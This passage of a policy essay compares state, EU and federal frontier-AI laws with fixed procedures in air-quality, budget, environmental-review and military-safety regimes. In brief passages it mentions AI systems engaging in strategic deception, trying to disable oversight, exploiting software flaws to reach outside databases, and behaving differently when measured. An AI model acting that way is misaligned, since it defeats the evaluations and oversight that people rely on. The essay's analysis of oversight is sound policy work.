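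These reasons only partly explain what California did next. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, uses the same compute threshold and exempts lower-revenue companies from most of its duties, so the objection about small but dangerous models applies to it at least as strongly. Business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce made this point when they asked for amendments, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential model. Newsom's request for evidence explains more, because SB 53 mostly requires developers to disclose information. It also burdens them much less.

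After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Legislators based SB 53 partly on that report, but then removed several of the bill's verification provisions. According to the committee, they dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Companies would no longer have to publish risk assessments of models they use internally, but would send the state confidential summaries instead.

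The Senate had passed an earlier version by 37 votes to 0, which supports the claim that people with different views of the danger can agree on a procedure. The later amendments suggest that agreement was easier on disclosure than on checking. Anthropic supported the bill, arguing that without it developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. That is a good reason to put a procedure into law, since a careless competitor can't then gain an advantage by dropping it.

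### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, copies much of SB 53 almost word for word, including the compute and revenue thresholds. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), makes a few potentially important changes. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, which leaves less room for generalities. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours. A repeated violation can cost up to $3 million.

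New York is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the Act. The office can write rules to implement the Act and consider further reporting or publication requirements, so it can tighten parts of the procedure without waiting for the legislature. It can't set danger thresholds for the companies. Large developers pay for the office in proportionate shares, which should help it afford the staff to check compliance.

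The Act's history shows why a statute shouldn't be treated as permanent. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that the legislature repealed and replaced the Act's central article before any of it took effect, and that the governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026. The version the legislature passed in 2025 allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times the final amounts. Congress could weaken the state laws further, because SB 53 expressly doesn't apply where federal law preempts it.

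Illinois went further on outside review. SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have access to technical experts in frontier model safety and must see the unredacted documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking.

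The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's framework and disclosure duties, explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. One of those duties is to follow the framework, so the audit should reveal if a developer promised a test and never ran it. The audit might not reveal that a threshold is far too high. In the example above, an auditor would report the developer that released its model in breach of the threshold of 40, but could approve the one that raised the threshold to 50 and published a reason.

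The developer has 30 days after receiving the audit report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Act entitles the state's emergency management agency and attorney general only to a redacted copy, whereas SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general see the full report. Illinois regulators will therefore depend on the auditor to say in the unredacted parts whether the redactions hide a problem. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the penalties match New York's.

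In all three states, only the attorney general can seek civil penalties for breaches of the framework duties. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the New York and Illinois laws expressly rule out private lawsuits, while California lets employees sue over retaliation. A critic who thinks a developer has broken its framework can publish the evidence but can't sue the company for it under these laws.

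### The European version

The compute threshold in the EU's AI Act is much easier to change than California's, because the Commission can amend it without new legislation if neither the European Parliament nor the Council objects. The Commission can also apply the same rules to models below the threshold, using criteria such as test results, the size of the training data or the number of business users. A scientific panel can alert it to models that the threshold has missed.

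The Act sets general duties to assess and reduce systemic risk from the most capable models. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), gives the details. A developer that signs the code writes a framework with its own risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk. It reassesses the framework at least every 12 months and records how and why it made each change. It may go ahead with a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable under those criteria, and it must explain why in a report to the Commission's AI Office. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified.

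The developer still sets the threshold, but unlike SB 53, the code requires it to give reasons for releasing a model as well as for changing a rule. The developer must also send those reasons to a regulator with some power to respond. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers start on August 2, 2026, and include requesting information, gaining access to models and recalling them. Regulators who can order a recall need some view of how much risk is too much, even if no law states it as a number.

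The European approach also has weaknesses. The code is voluntary, and a developer can try to show compliance with the Act in another way. Much of the reasoning also goes only to the AI Office, because signatories have to publish summaries only when necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Californians can read less of the reasoning behind a release, but anyone can check what a company publishes there, whereas the European system relies more on the competence of one office.

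| | What the text fixes | Who sets the danger threshold | Who can change the coverage thresholds | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | No release at unreasonable risk; safety protocol; yearly audit | A court, if the attorney general sues | State agency for compute, with a board's approval | Auditor, attorney general |
| SB 53 | Framework; yearly review; reasons for changes | Developer | Legislature, with a department's advice | Attorney general; emergency office for incidents |
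| RAISE Act | Same, in more detail; registration | Developer | Legislature, with the new office's advice | New office, attorney general |
| SB 315 | Same as SB 53, plus a yearly audit and registration | Developer | Legislature, with an agency's advice | Auditor, state agency, attorney general |
| EU AI Act and code | Duty to assess and reduce risk; under the code, a framework and reasons for release | Developer, but the Commission can intervene | Commission | AI Office, outside evaluators |

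### The defence of "trust but verify"

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, is the fullest recent defence of California's approach. Much as Casper and colleagues argued for process rules in general, it argues that the approach produces evidence for later policies at a time when acting too early could entrench ineffective ones. Because companies have most of the technical expertise, they design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies verify their claims.

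Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter" in governing advanced AI. They think California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for the possibility that AI fully automates AI research. On this view, SB 53 is a first step, and making all of it hard to change would make little sense. Yet they expect the choices California makes now, such as how detailed frameworks must be, to shape how it manages risks for years. An early procedure may therefore become entrenched because people get used to it, even if nobody meant to lock it in.

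Some of the report's authors have direct experience with the approach. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the group that recommended it to Newsom and now works at Anthropic. Michael Chen has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Both finished their work on the report before taking these jobs. Their experience probably made the report better informed, but it also makes their support for the approach less surprising than an outsider's would be.

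The most serious objection is that compliance is hard to verify. SB 53 doesn't give any agency the right to test a model or read an unredacted framework on request. Developers must keep redacted information for five years, which might help the attorney general in a lawsuit, but someone first has to suspect a violation. The law protects employees who work on critical safety risks from retaliation if they report a violation. It doesn't protect contractors, so an outside tester who finds a problem has less protection than one of these employees would.

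The law's definition of a critical safety incident also excludes much of the evidence that Carnegie's argument depends on. If thieves steal a model's weights, the developer has to report this as unauthorised access only if it results in death or injury. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues mention models that exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Such events would usually fall outside the definition too, unless they caused catastrophic harm or the model deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher risk. Near misses are most of the evidence anyone will get about rare disasters, but an amendment to SB 53 narrowed several categories of incident to cases of actual harm.

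California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the public will see only a yearly summary that combines incidents and doesn't identify the companies. There are good reasons to keep security flaws secret, but outside researchers can't learn much from such a summary.

Another objection is that nobody may be able to verify the most important claims. Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* notes that California's expert report described AI systems engaging in strategic deception and trying to disable oversight. Such behavior would undermine an outside evaluation, but it would undermine a fixed threshold based on a test score at least as much. SB 53 also lets the developer's own framework set the burden of proof, so an inconclusive test need not stop a release.

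Business groups argued that SB 53's $1 million fine was excessive for what might be only a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. But most of SB 53's duties are to produce documents, so a general right to correct mistakes after being caught would let a company postpone its disclosures until the attorney general noticed. A right to correct only immaterial errors, such as a mistyped date, would address the reasonable part of the complaint with little effect on disclosure.

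### A federal review without public rules

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 article in Lawfare, a legal publication, described the result as a de facto licensing system. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

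The federal government has thus shown it can keep a model off the market, a power SB 53 gives no state agency. But the public can't see which tests a model must pass, who makes the decision, or whether officials treat competing companies alike. If the government raised or lowered its threshold, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had learned something or given in to pressure. Other developers can't learn from the decisions either, and a later president can revoke the order, as happened to President Biden's 2023 order.

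## What happened when other fields fixed the procedure?

California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so it is too early to tell whether its procedure will last or do much good. Other fields have had fixed procedures for decades. US air quality law requires regular scientific review and lets officials change the limits. Britain has kept its independent forecaster while successive governments have replaced their budget rules. US agencies have written environmental impact statements since 1970. The British military had a written safety argument for its Nimrod aircraft, but one caught fire in 2006, killing everyone on board.

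For each case, we can ask whether the procedure stayed in place when it became a burden, whether the thresholds changed in response to evidence, and whether the procedure changed any decision. Four well-known cases can help show how fixed procedures succeed and fail, but not how often they work. The Nimrod, for example, is well known because its procedure failed.

### Fine particles in American air

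The Clean Air Act of 1970 requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit common air pollutants but leaves the numbers to the agency. According to the court ruling in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency*, published by FindLaw, the EPA summarises the science on a pollutant, proposes a limit based on it, takes public comments and then decides. Since 1977 the agency has also had to review the science and the limits thoroughly every five years. A committee of outside experts does its own review about a year earlier and recommends changes. The head of the EPA can reject the advice but must explain any important departure from it.

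Congress did specify what the main limits must achieve: they must be "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". The Supreme Court held in 2001 that the EPA may not weigh costs when it sets them. The EPA also may not relax a limit because some states will struggle to meet it, although it can take that into account in enforcement. So the law fixes both a procedure and a substantive aim, and it rules out cost, the most tempting excuse for missing that aim. An AI equivalent would make a developer set its danger thresholds without considering lost sales, which SB 53 does not require.

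EPA's *Timeline of Particulate Matter (PM) National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS)* lists every decision on fine particles, which are at most 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across. The limits are yearly averages in micrograms per cubic metre.

| Decision published | Limit | President | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1997 | 15 | Clinton | First limit for particles this small |
| October 2006 | 15 | G. W. Bush | Kept |
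| January 2013 | 12 | Obama | Tightened |
| December 2020 | 12 | Trump | Kept |
| March 2024 | 9 | Biden | Tightened |

The EPA has also changed which particles it measures. The first limit, set in 1971, covered all suspended particles. In 1987 the EPA switched to particles of up to 10 thousandths of a millimetre, and ten years later it added the limit for fine particles. If Congress had written the 1971 number into the statute, the EPA would have needed new legislation each time scientists learned more about which particles mattered. This is probably the best evidence in any of the four cases for leaving thresholds open, because the EPA used a review procedure from 1977 to set a limit in 1997 for a category of pollutant it had not regulated before.

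The five-year deadline has worked less well. The gaps between the first four decisions were about nine, six and eight years, so the EPA missed the deadline each time. Its only quick revision came in 2024, and the law allowed that revision but didn't require it.

#### Evidence and elections

In 2006 the EPA kept the limit at 15 although its staff and scientific advisers had recommended 13 to 14, according to Legal Planet's *Another Posthumous Loss for the Bush EPA* (2009). States and health groups sued. In 2009 a federal appeals court found that the agency hadn't adequately explained why its limits protected health with a margin of safety, and sent them back to the agency, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *American Farm Bureau Federation v. EPA*. The duty to explain therefore exposed a weak decision, but the EPA didn't adopt the limit of 12 until more than six years after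 its 2006 decision.

The next two decisions show how much room the procedure leaves for judgement. Researchers had linked fine particles to illness or death in many places, each with its own average pollution level. In 2020 the administrator took the mean of those averages, 13.5, and noted that the existing limit of 12 was below it. In 2024 a new administrator took the lowest average in a key US study, 9.3, and set the limit just under that. Under the first method, some people will breathe air as dirty as the air in which a study found harm, which the second method is meant to prevent. Experiments can't determine which method is right, because the choice depends on how much risk people should accept.

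There was also new evidence, including the study that reported 9.3. The outside committee had split over the limit of 12 before the 2020 decision, but before the 2024 decision it agreed unanimously that 12 was too high. Most of its members had changed in between, which weakens the comparison. But one of the two who stayed had previously supported 12 and now thought it inadequate. One person's change of mind isn't much evidence, but it is harder to attribute to politics than a new committee's vote.

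Still, all five decisions followed party lines. Democratic administrations introduced or tightened the limit, and Republican ones kept it. Most plausibly, evidence determined the direction of change and elections determined the timing. No administration has raised the limit through the normal procedure, which is a better record than that of AI thresholds, some of which companies have loosened.

Particles may be an unusually favourable case, though. The Supreme Court has described them as harmful at any concentration above zero, so more research tends to justify a lower limit. AI research could produce good reasons to move a threshold in either direction.

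#### A limit without its consequences

In November 2025, under President Trump, the EPA asked a court to strike down its own limit of 9. It argued that any revision, even one outside the five-year cycle, needed the full thorough review, which the Biden administration hadn't done. The EPA was using a duty that Congress wrote to keep limits from falling behind the science to argue for returning to an older limit. The court refused in June 2026, holding that requiring a full review for every revision would prevent the EPA from responding promptly to new science.

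The request would have spared the EPA a new rulemaking (Vargas, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*). In a rulemaking, the agency would have had to publish a proposal, answer comments and defend the higher limit as protective of health. Business groups and 25 states asked the Supreme Court in August to take the case, according to *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA’s Air Rule* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026).

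Meanwhile, the limit of 9 has had much less effect than its survival suggests. After a new limit, the EPA has two years to declare which areas exceed it. Once it does, states must write plans to clean up the air, and large new sources of pollution in the affected areas must offset their emissions. In *Alliance of Nurses for Healthy Environments v. Zeldin* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that the EPA missed the deadline of February 7, 2026 without classifying any state. The judge gave it until February 6, 2027. Groups suing the agency had shown that only 73 counties exceeded the limit on 2025 data, and that officials could easily classify thousands of others.

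EPA's *Final Rule to Strengthen the National Air Quality Health Standard* (2024) estimated that the limit of 9 would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths in 2032. With this delay, the agency postponed some of that benefit without changing the limit or giving a scientific reason. An AI developer could similarly delay safeguards under a strict threshold if they applied only after the company declared that a model had crossed it. A drafter can reduce this risk by making the safeguards start automatically when the deadline for a declaration passes.

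#### Replacing the reviewers

The outside committee still exists, but two administrations have dismissed all its members. The Biden administration did so in 2021, according to the American Thoracic Society's *Biden Administration Issues Executive Order on Wide Range of Environmental Issues* (2021). The Trump administration did so in January 2025, according to The Hill's *EPA dismisses clean air, science advisory boards*, and the EPA said it wanted to reverse the politicisation of the panel under Biden. The seats then stayed empty for more than a year.

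EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members* (2026) lists the seven people who filled the advisory committee's seats in March 2026. They include two state regulators and employees of a steelmaker and a carbon products company. *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel* (Reilly and Guillén, 2026) reported that none of the seven was an academic researcher, although academics usually make up most of the committee. The new chair had led the contested particle review during Trump's first term.

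An administration that can replace every reviewer can probably get the advice it wants while following the statute. A change of members doesn't prove that the advice got worse, though, and industry experts can know a great deal about pollution. Mondaq's *EPA Again Reconstitutes the SAB and CASAC* suggests that the fights over membership may have arisen because courts give the committee's recommendations so much weight. If so, strengthening a review panel also gives people more reason to capture it, and a law that gives reviewers influence should specify who can appoint and remove them.

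### Britain's budget rules and its forecaster

In February 2010 Britain's Labour government passed the Fiscal Responsibility Act, which required the government to halve the budget deficit, as a share of the economy, within four years. Labour lost power that May. The new government repealed this fixed threshold about a year after it became law, through the Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011. The 2011 Act also entrenched a procedure by giving a permanent legal basis to the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), an independent forecaster that the new government had set up in 2010.

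The OBR took over the official forecasts of the economy and the public finances because ministers who make their own forecasts have a reason to be optimistic. The 2011 Act requires it to publish at least two forecasts each financial year. The OBR also judges whether the government is more likely than not to meet its budget rules. The chancellor, who is the finance minister, needs the consent of a parliamentary committee to appoint or dismiss the OBR's leaders. That protection is much stronger than anything the EPA's advisers have.

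The rules themselves have kept changing. In 2010 George Osborne aimed to have public debt falling as a share of the economy by 2015–16, but he missed that target. In 2015 he promised an overall surplus by 2019–20. After the Brexit referendum his successor, Philip Hammond, replaced this with a limit on borrowing. Later chancellors rewrote the rules in 2022 and 2024, and the 2024 change used a different definition of debt that left more room for public investment.

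Some of these changes followed real shocks, and a government that had stuck to the 2015 rule through the pandemic would have done a lot of damage. Others came when a target was about to become expensive or embarrassing. The government writes its own rules and can change them with a House of Commons vote, which it can normally win. Unlike the EPA, it doesn't have to answer the advice of a body of outside experts. The OBR can't stop a chancellor from relaxing a rule, but it makes it hard to pretend the government was on course to meet the old one.

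#### The budget without a forecast

On September 23, 2022, Chancellor Kwasi Kwarteng announced tax cuts that would cost about £45 billion a year by 2026–27. The OBR had sent him a draft forecast on his first day in office, 17 days earlier, and had offered to update it for the announcement, but he didn't ask it to. This was legal because the 2011 Act required two forecasts a year but didn't require one for any particular decision.

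The pound fell to a record low against the dollar, and the government's borrowing costs jumped. On September 28 the Bank of England began buying government bonds to stop a spiral of forced selling by pension funds. Kwarteng lost his job on October 14. His replacement, Jeremy Hunt, reversed most of the tax cuts three days later, and Prime Minister Liz Truss announced her resignation on October 20.

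The missing forecast was only one of several causes of the fall in bond prices, so the episode doesn't prove that skipping a procedure brings disaster. Investors also disliked the extra borrowing, interest rates were rising around the world, and the pension funds' investment strategies made the fall worse. The chancellor might have announced something smaller after seeing a forecast, but the forecast might equally have shown such a large gap in the public finances that investors would have sold anyway. The lack of a forecast probably made investors less willing to trust the government's figures, though nobody can say how much of the damage this caused.

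The next Labour government closed the gap with the Budget Responsibility Act 2024. Before ministers announce measures that cost at least 1 percent of national income in any year, the Treasury must ask the OBR to assess them. If ministers announce the measures without that request, the OBR must prepare a report anyway. Temporary responses to an emergency are exempt. The 2022 tax cuts would have been well above the 1 percent threshold.

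The reform is useful to anyone drafting an AI procedure because it requires an assessment when a decision is made, rather than on a fixed schedule. Anthropic's Risk Reports still mostly follow a fixed schedule, as the OBR's forecasts did in 2022. Under the British law, the report also appears even if ministers disobey and never request it. But ministers can go ahead despite a damning report, and the 1 percent figure is a threshold that may need changing.

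#### Changing a decision, and dressing one up

There is decent evidence that the OBR affects policy. In March 2025 it forecast that Chancellor Rachel Reeves would miss her main budget rule by about £4 billion. She announced welfare cuts and other savings that restored the margin to £9.9 billion, the same as the previous October. The forecast had this effect because there was a threshold to compare it with, and without one Reeves could have ignored the same deterioration.

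The exact match is less encouraging, because forecasts of the public finances are often wrong by far more than £9.9 billion. Adjusting welfare policy to hit that margin treats a rough estimate as a precise one. An AI developer could likewise keep adjusting a safeguard until a model passes its test by a margin that looks comfortable.

Governments have also learned to supply the OBR with convenient assumptions. By law it must base its forecasts on stated policy and may not study the effects of alternatives. Official plans long assumed that the tax on petrol would rise with inflation, but chancellors kept cancelling the rise after 2011, so the forecasts counted revenue that never arrived. The OBR repeatedly pointed this out but had to keep using the stated policy. An outside reviewer of an AI model would have the same problem if it had to accept the developer's description of how people will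 use it.

The OBR has also made mistakes, most notably by expecting for years that productivity growth would recover. In November 2025 the government said that the OBR would judge compliance with the budget rules once a year instead of twice. That may make policy more stable, but it also gives the OBR fewer chances to report publicly that a chancellor is missing the rules.

### Environmental impact statements

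The National Environmental Policy Act, signed in 1970, comes closest to a purely procedural commitment. Before a federal agency takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, it must write a detailed statement of the effects and the alternatives. The public can comment on a draft. Unlike the Clean Air Act, the law sets no limit on how much harm the agency may approve.

The Supreme Court made this explicit in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The US Forest Service wanted to permit a ski resort in a national forest in Washington state, and its impact statement discussed the likely harm to a herd of mule deer. Opponents argued that the agency also needed a complete plan for reducing the harm. The Court unanimously disagreed. Once the agency had followed the procedure, it could have approved the resort even if that meant losing the entire herd, because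 the Act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

SB 53 leaves AI developers much the same freedom, subject to their own frameworks.

#### A long life and a heavy burden

The procedure has lasted more than half a century, although it is a great burden on the agencies that follow it. The White House Council on Environmental Quality, which oversees the Act, reported in 2020 that statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average. The final documents averaged more than 600 pages. Much less is known about cost. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that most agencies didn't track it. The Department of Energy did, and it paid contractors a median of $1.4 million per statement.

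The typical burden is smaller than these figures suggest, because fewer than one in a hundred environmental reviews under the Act is a full statement. The figures also don't show how much delay the statements cause, since a project can spend those years waiting for money, other permits or a new design. An agency might have taken three years even without a statement to write.

Agencies write long reviews partly because they fear lawsuits, in which opponents can use any omission against them. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours faster permits, studied appeals court cases from 2013 to 2022 and found that agencies won about 80 percent of them, but that the cases ended an average of 4.2 years after the agency published its review. Most of a procedure's burden can therefore come from disputes over whether it was followed, and these disputes add little protection when the agency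 was right.

The Supreme Court responded to such complaints in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). The case concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah. The impact statement ran to more than 3,600 pages, yet a lower court wanted more analysis of the drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed the lower court's decision without dissent. It held that the agency didn't have to study the effects of separate projects, that judges should defer substantially to agencies on what a statement covers, and that a flaw in a statement doesn't necessarily invalidate the approval.

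Congress had already tried to shorten the process in 2023, with a general deadline of two years and a usual limit of 150 pages. In 2025 the White House council withdrew the regulations that had governed how all agencies applied the Act. The central duty has survived, but agencies now have more freedom to decide what it involves.

#### Did the statements change any projects?

Some officials think so. In 1992 Energy Secretary James Watkins told Congress that he was grateful for the Act because the review had held off pressure to choose a technology for a new nuclear weapons reactor too early, and that the choice would have been wrong. Watkins is fairly credible because he was praising a rule that constrained him, but this is one person's account of one decision. The Government Accountability Office found that agencies had little data on the reviews' benefits, which are mostly hard to measure.

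The procedure may have a more general effect before anyone writes a full statement. Bradley Karkkainen, a law professor, argued in *Toward a Smarter NEPA* (2002) that agencies often redesign projects, for example by routing a road around a wetland, so that the effects are no longer "significant" and they need only a much shorter document. On this account, the procedure improves projects partly because agencies want to avoid it. Karkkainen also noted that nobody has to check later whether the promised changes worked, so some of the improvement may exist only in the document.

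AI developers could respond to a burdensome review in the same way. If a law required a six-month review for models above a certain level of danger, a developer might remove some hazardous biology data from training to stay below that level, which would make the model safer. It might instead choose a test on which the model scored just under the level, and an outsider might not be able to tell whether the model was any less dangerous. A burdensome review therefore gives developers a reason to reduce the danger only if that is easier than lowering the test score.

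### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case, the kind of written argument that OpenAI and Google DeepMind now use for AI models, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to operate the system. Operators can choose their evidence, so the method should cope well with new technology. But it can fail badly, as it did with Britain's Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft that entered service in 1969.

On September 2, 2006, the Nimrod aircraft XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer whom the government asked to investigate, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling and met an exposed part of a very hot air duct. The danger had existed for decades because it came from the aircraft's design and from modifications made in the 1970s and 1980s.

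The aircraft's safety case should have included the hazard that led to the accident. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, prepared it between 2001 and 2005 for the Ministry of Defence team that managed the aircraft, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish" and thought that the best chance of preventing the accident had been wasted.

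He found failures at every stage. BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified" when it handed over its work, and gave the ministry the impression that the job was complete. The ministry's team had delegated the project to someone relatively junior and didn't check the work properly. QinetiQ went along with the sign-off without reading the reports carefully enough. In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which should have made everyone look again at that part of the aircraft.

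The Nimrod had flown for more than 30 years, so people assumed that it was safe and treated the safety case as a way to document this. The engineers weren't all incompetent or dishonest, and on most days the assumption would have looked correct. But an analyst who already believes the conclusion has little reason to spend a week checking one compartment full of pipes. The same thing could happen with an AI model that resembles five earlier ones, none of which caused a catastrophe.

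On paper, the Nimrod had versions of the three procedures that people now propose for AI, which were a hazard assessment, a written rationale and an outside adviser. The ministry also had a substantive aim, because its policy required it to reduce risks as far as was reasonably practicable. None of this helped, because nobody had correctly assessed the danger. An aim can stop an organisation from accepting a known risk, but it doesn't make anybody look harder for other risks.

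The safety case was not public, so outside engineers and the people who flew in the aircraft had little chance to criticise it. Publication would have added readers who didn't depend on the project for their income, and even a non-specialist could have noticed the large number of open hazards. It still might not have saved XV230, because few outsiders would have known enough about the fuel system, and the military has reasons to keep some details secret.

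Haddon-Cave also blamed the wider organisation. Years of budget cuts and reorganisation had shifted the ministry's attention from safety to financial targets. People still carried out the steps of the procedure, but with less time and expertise for each one. This failure was harder to see than Kwarteng's. Everybody could see that his budget had no forecast, but a badly made safety case looks like a good one unless someone examines it closely.

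He wanted the military to keep using safety cases, but shorter ones, written by people who knew the aircraft and easy for its operators to understand. He suggested calling them "risk cases", because "safety case" presupposes that the aircraft is safe. He also recommended an independent regulator with real authority over airworthiness. The ministry created the Military Aviation Authority in 2010. One disaster can't show whether safety cases do more good than harm overall, because the fires they prevent don't lead to public inquiries.

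### The four cases compared

| | What was hard to change | Did it survive pressure? | Did evidence move the threshold? | Did it change decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US air limits | Review, outside advice, reasons, and the aim of protecting health | The law did; deadlines slipped and presidents replaced the advisers | Yes, though elections affected the timing | Yes, often years late |
| UK public finances | Independent forecasts | Mostly; a chancellor avoided one in 2022, and Parliament then tightened the law | Sometimes; convenience also played a part | Yes, when there was a budget rule to miss |
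| US impact statements | A written study before major federal actions | Yes, but courts and officials have narrowed it | The law sets no limit on harm | Sometimes, mainly through redesign; good data are scarce |
| Nimrod safety case | A written safety argument, with an independent adviser | In form only | The required level of safety did not change | Not in time to prevent the accident |

Air quality and the public finances were the two cases with the clearest effects on decisions, and in both, somebody outside the procedure could compare its results with a stated goal. But the Nimrod case also had a goal, and the impact statements seem to have improved some projects without one. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of a goal from the effects of their other differences.

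### How far the analogy goes

The EPA has changed its limit for fine particles twice since 1997, while Anthropic issued five versions of its policy in less than five months of 2026. The air limit that the EPA failed to justify in 2006 stayed in place until 2013, which is longer than the time since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A procedure that slow to correct mistakes would be nearly useless for frontier AI, even if it always reached the right answer eventually. An AI law that copied the Clean Air Act would need reviews every few months and consequences that take effect without a lawsuit.

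Mistakes are also easier to see in the older fields. Monitors measure airborne particles every day, and researchers can compare death rates in cleaner and dirtier cities. Governments can see every month whether tax revenue has come in. Frontier AI has no comparable record of catastrophes to learn from, and AI models, unlike particles, may behave differently when someone is measuring them.

Some mistakes are also easier to undo than others. Hunt cancelled most of the 2022 tax cuts 24 days after Kwarteng announced them, and much of the turmoil in the bond market then subsided. A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. Impact statements are the better comparison here, because a dam or a railway is also hard to remove, and the law therefore requires the study before the agency acts.

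The largest difference between these cases and frontier AI is who makes the decision. The EPA and the federal agencies that write impact statements are public bodies, and voters can remove the ministers who set Britain's budgets. A frontier developer mostly judges its own product, and neither the European Commission nor the US government runs a public procedure like the EPA's for setting danger thresholds. Of the four cases, the Nimrod is the closest to frontier AI. The Ministry of Defence owned the aircraft, needed it to keep flying and was responsible for certifying its safety, and the company that wrote the analysis had also built the aircraft.

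Some differences make AI easier to regulate. The EPA must track pollution across thousands of counties, whereas only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so a small team of experts could examine each model closely. Frequent releases also give reviewers more chances to find and fix flaws in their review process. A regulator on a five-year cycle gets eight chances in 40 years. An AI reviewer who sees a new model every two months could get eight in 16 months, provided that someone records what each review missed and is free to change the next one.

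## When does a required procedure become paperwork?

The Nimrod aircraft had a safety case, but nobody had properly checked the part that caught fire. This is an extreme example of paper compliance, in which an organisation produces the required documents without letting them affect its decisions. Scholars have described at least three ways this can happen in ordinary organisations without anyone being dishonest. But a duty to produce documents sometimes does good, since other research has found that merely requiring companies to write a plan can cut pollution.

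### Keeping the structure apart from the work

In their classic account, *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect a respectable organisation to have them, whether or not they help. For example, a company sets up a safety department because it would look negligent without one. If the department's rules then slow the work down, managers can keep both efficiency and respectability by leaving the department in place and letting the work carry on as before. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling.

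Decoupling lasts because managers and outsiders assume good faith instead of looking closely. An inspection would expose the gap between procedure and practice, so they avoid it. They also count activities instead of results. In Meyer and Rowan's example, a hospital's goal becomes treating patients rather than curing them. An AI company could similarly report how many evaluations it ran, but that number would be weak evidence that the evaluations could have found a danger.

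Someone inside the company might first notice decoupling in the launch schedule. Suppose managers announce a launch for June 1, the testers receive the final model on May 25, and the safety report is due on launch day. Even if the testers work honestly and hard, acting on a worrying result on May 30 would mean disrupting a marketing campaign and several customers' plans. People at the launch meeting would mark the evaluation as complete without asking what it had found.

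Meyer and Rowan's paper was theoretical, so it doesn't show how common this is. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel tested a related question in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), using American industrial facilities that had promised to police their own compliance with the Clean Air Act. The facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them closely. Those with poor records were less likely to, which is discouraging because their follow-through matters most.

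### Deciding what counts as compliance

American civil rights law banned discrimination in employment but gave employers little guidance on how to comply. Many responded by creating equal opportunity offices and writing internal rules against discrimination. Lauren Edelman traced the spread of these structures through a survey of 346 organisations in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992). She argued that because the law was vague, emphasised procedure and had weak enforcement, employers could help define what obeying it meant. In later work, Edelman and colleagues found that judges increasingly treated the existence of such structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether the structures worked.

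A required procedure can become paperwork even when employers follow the law as they understand it, because their understanding gradually becomes the accepted one.

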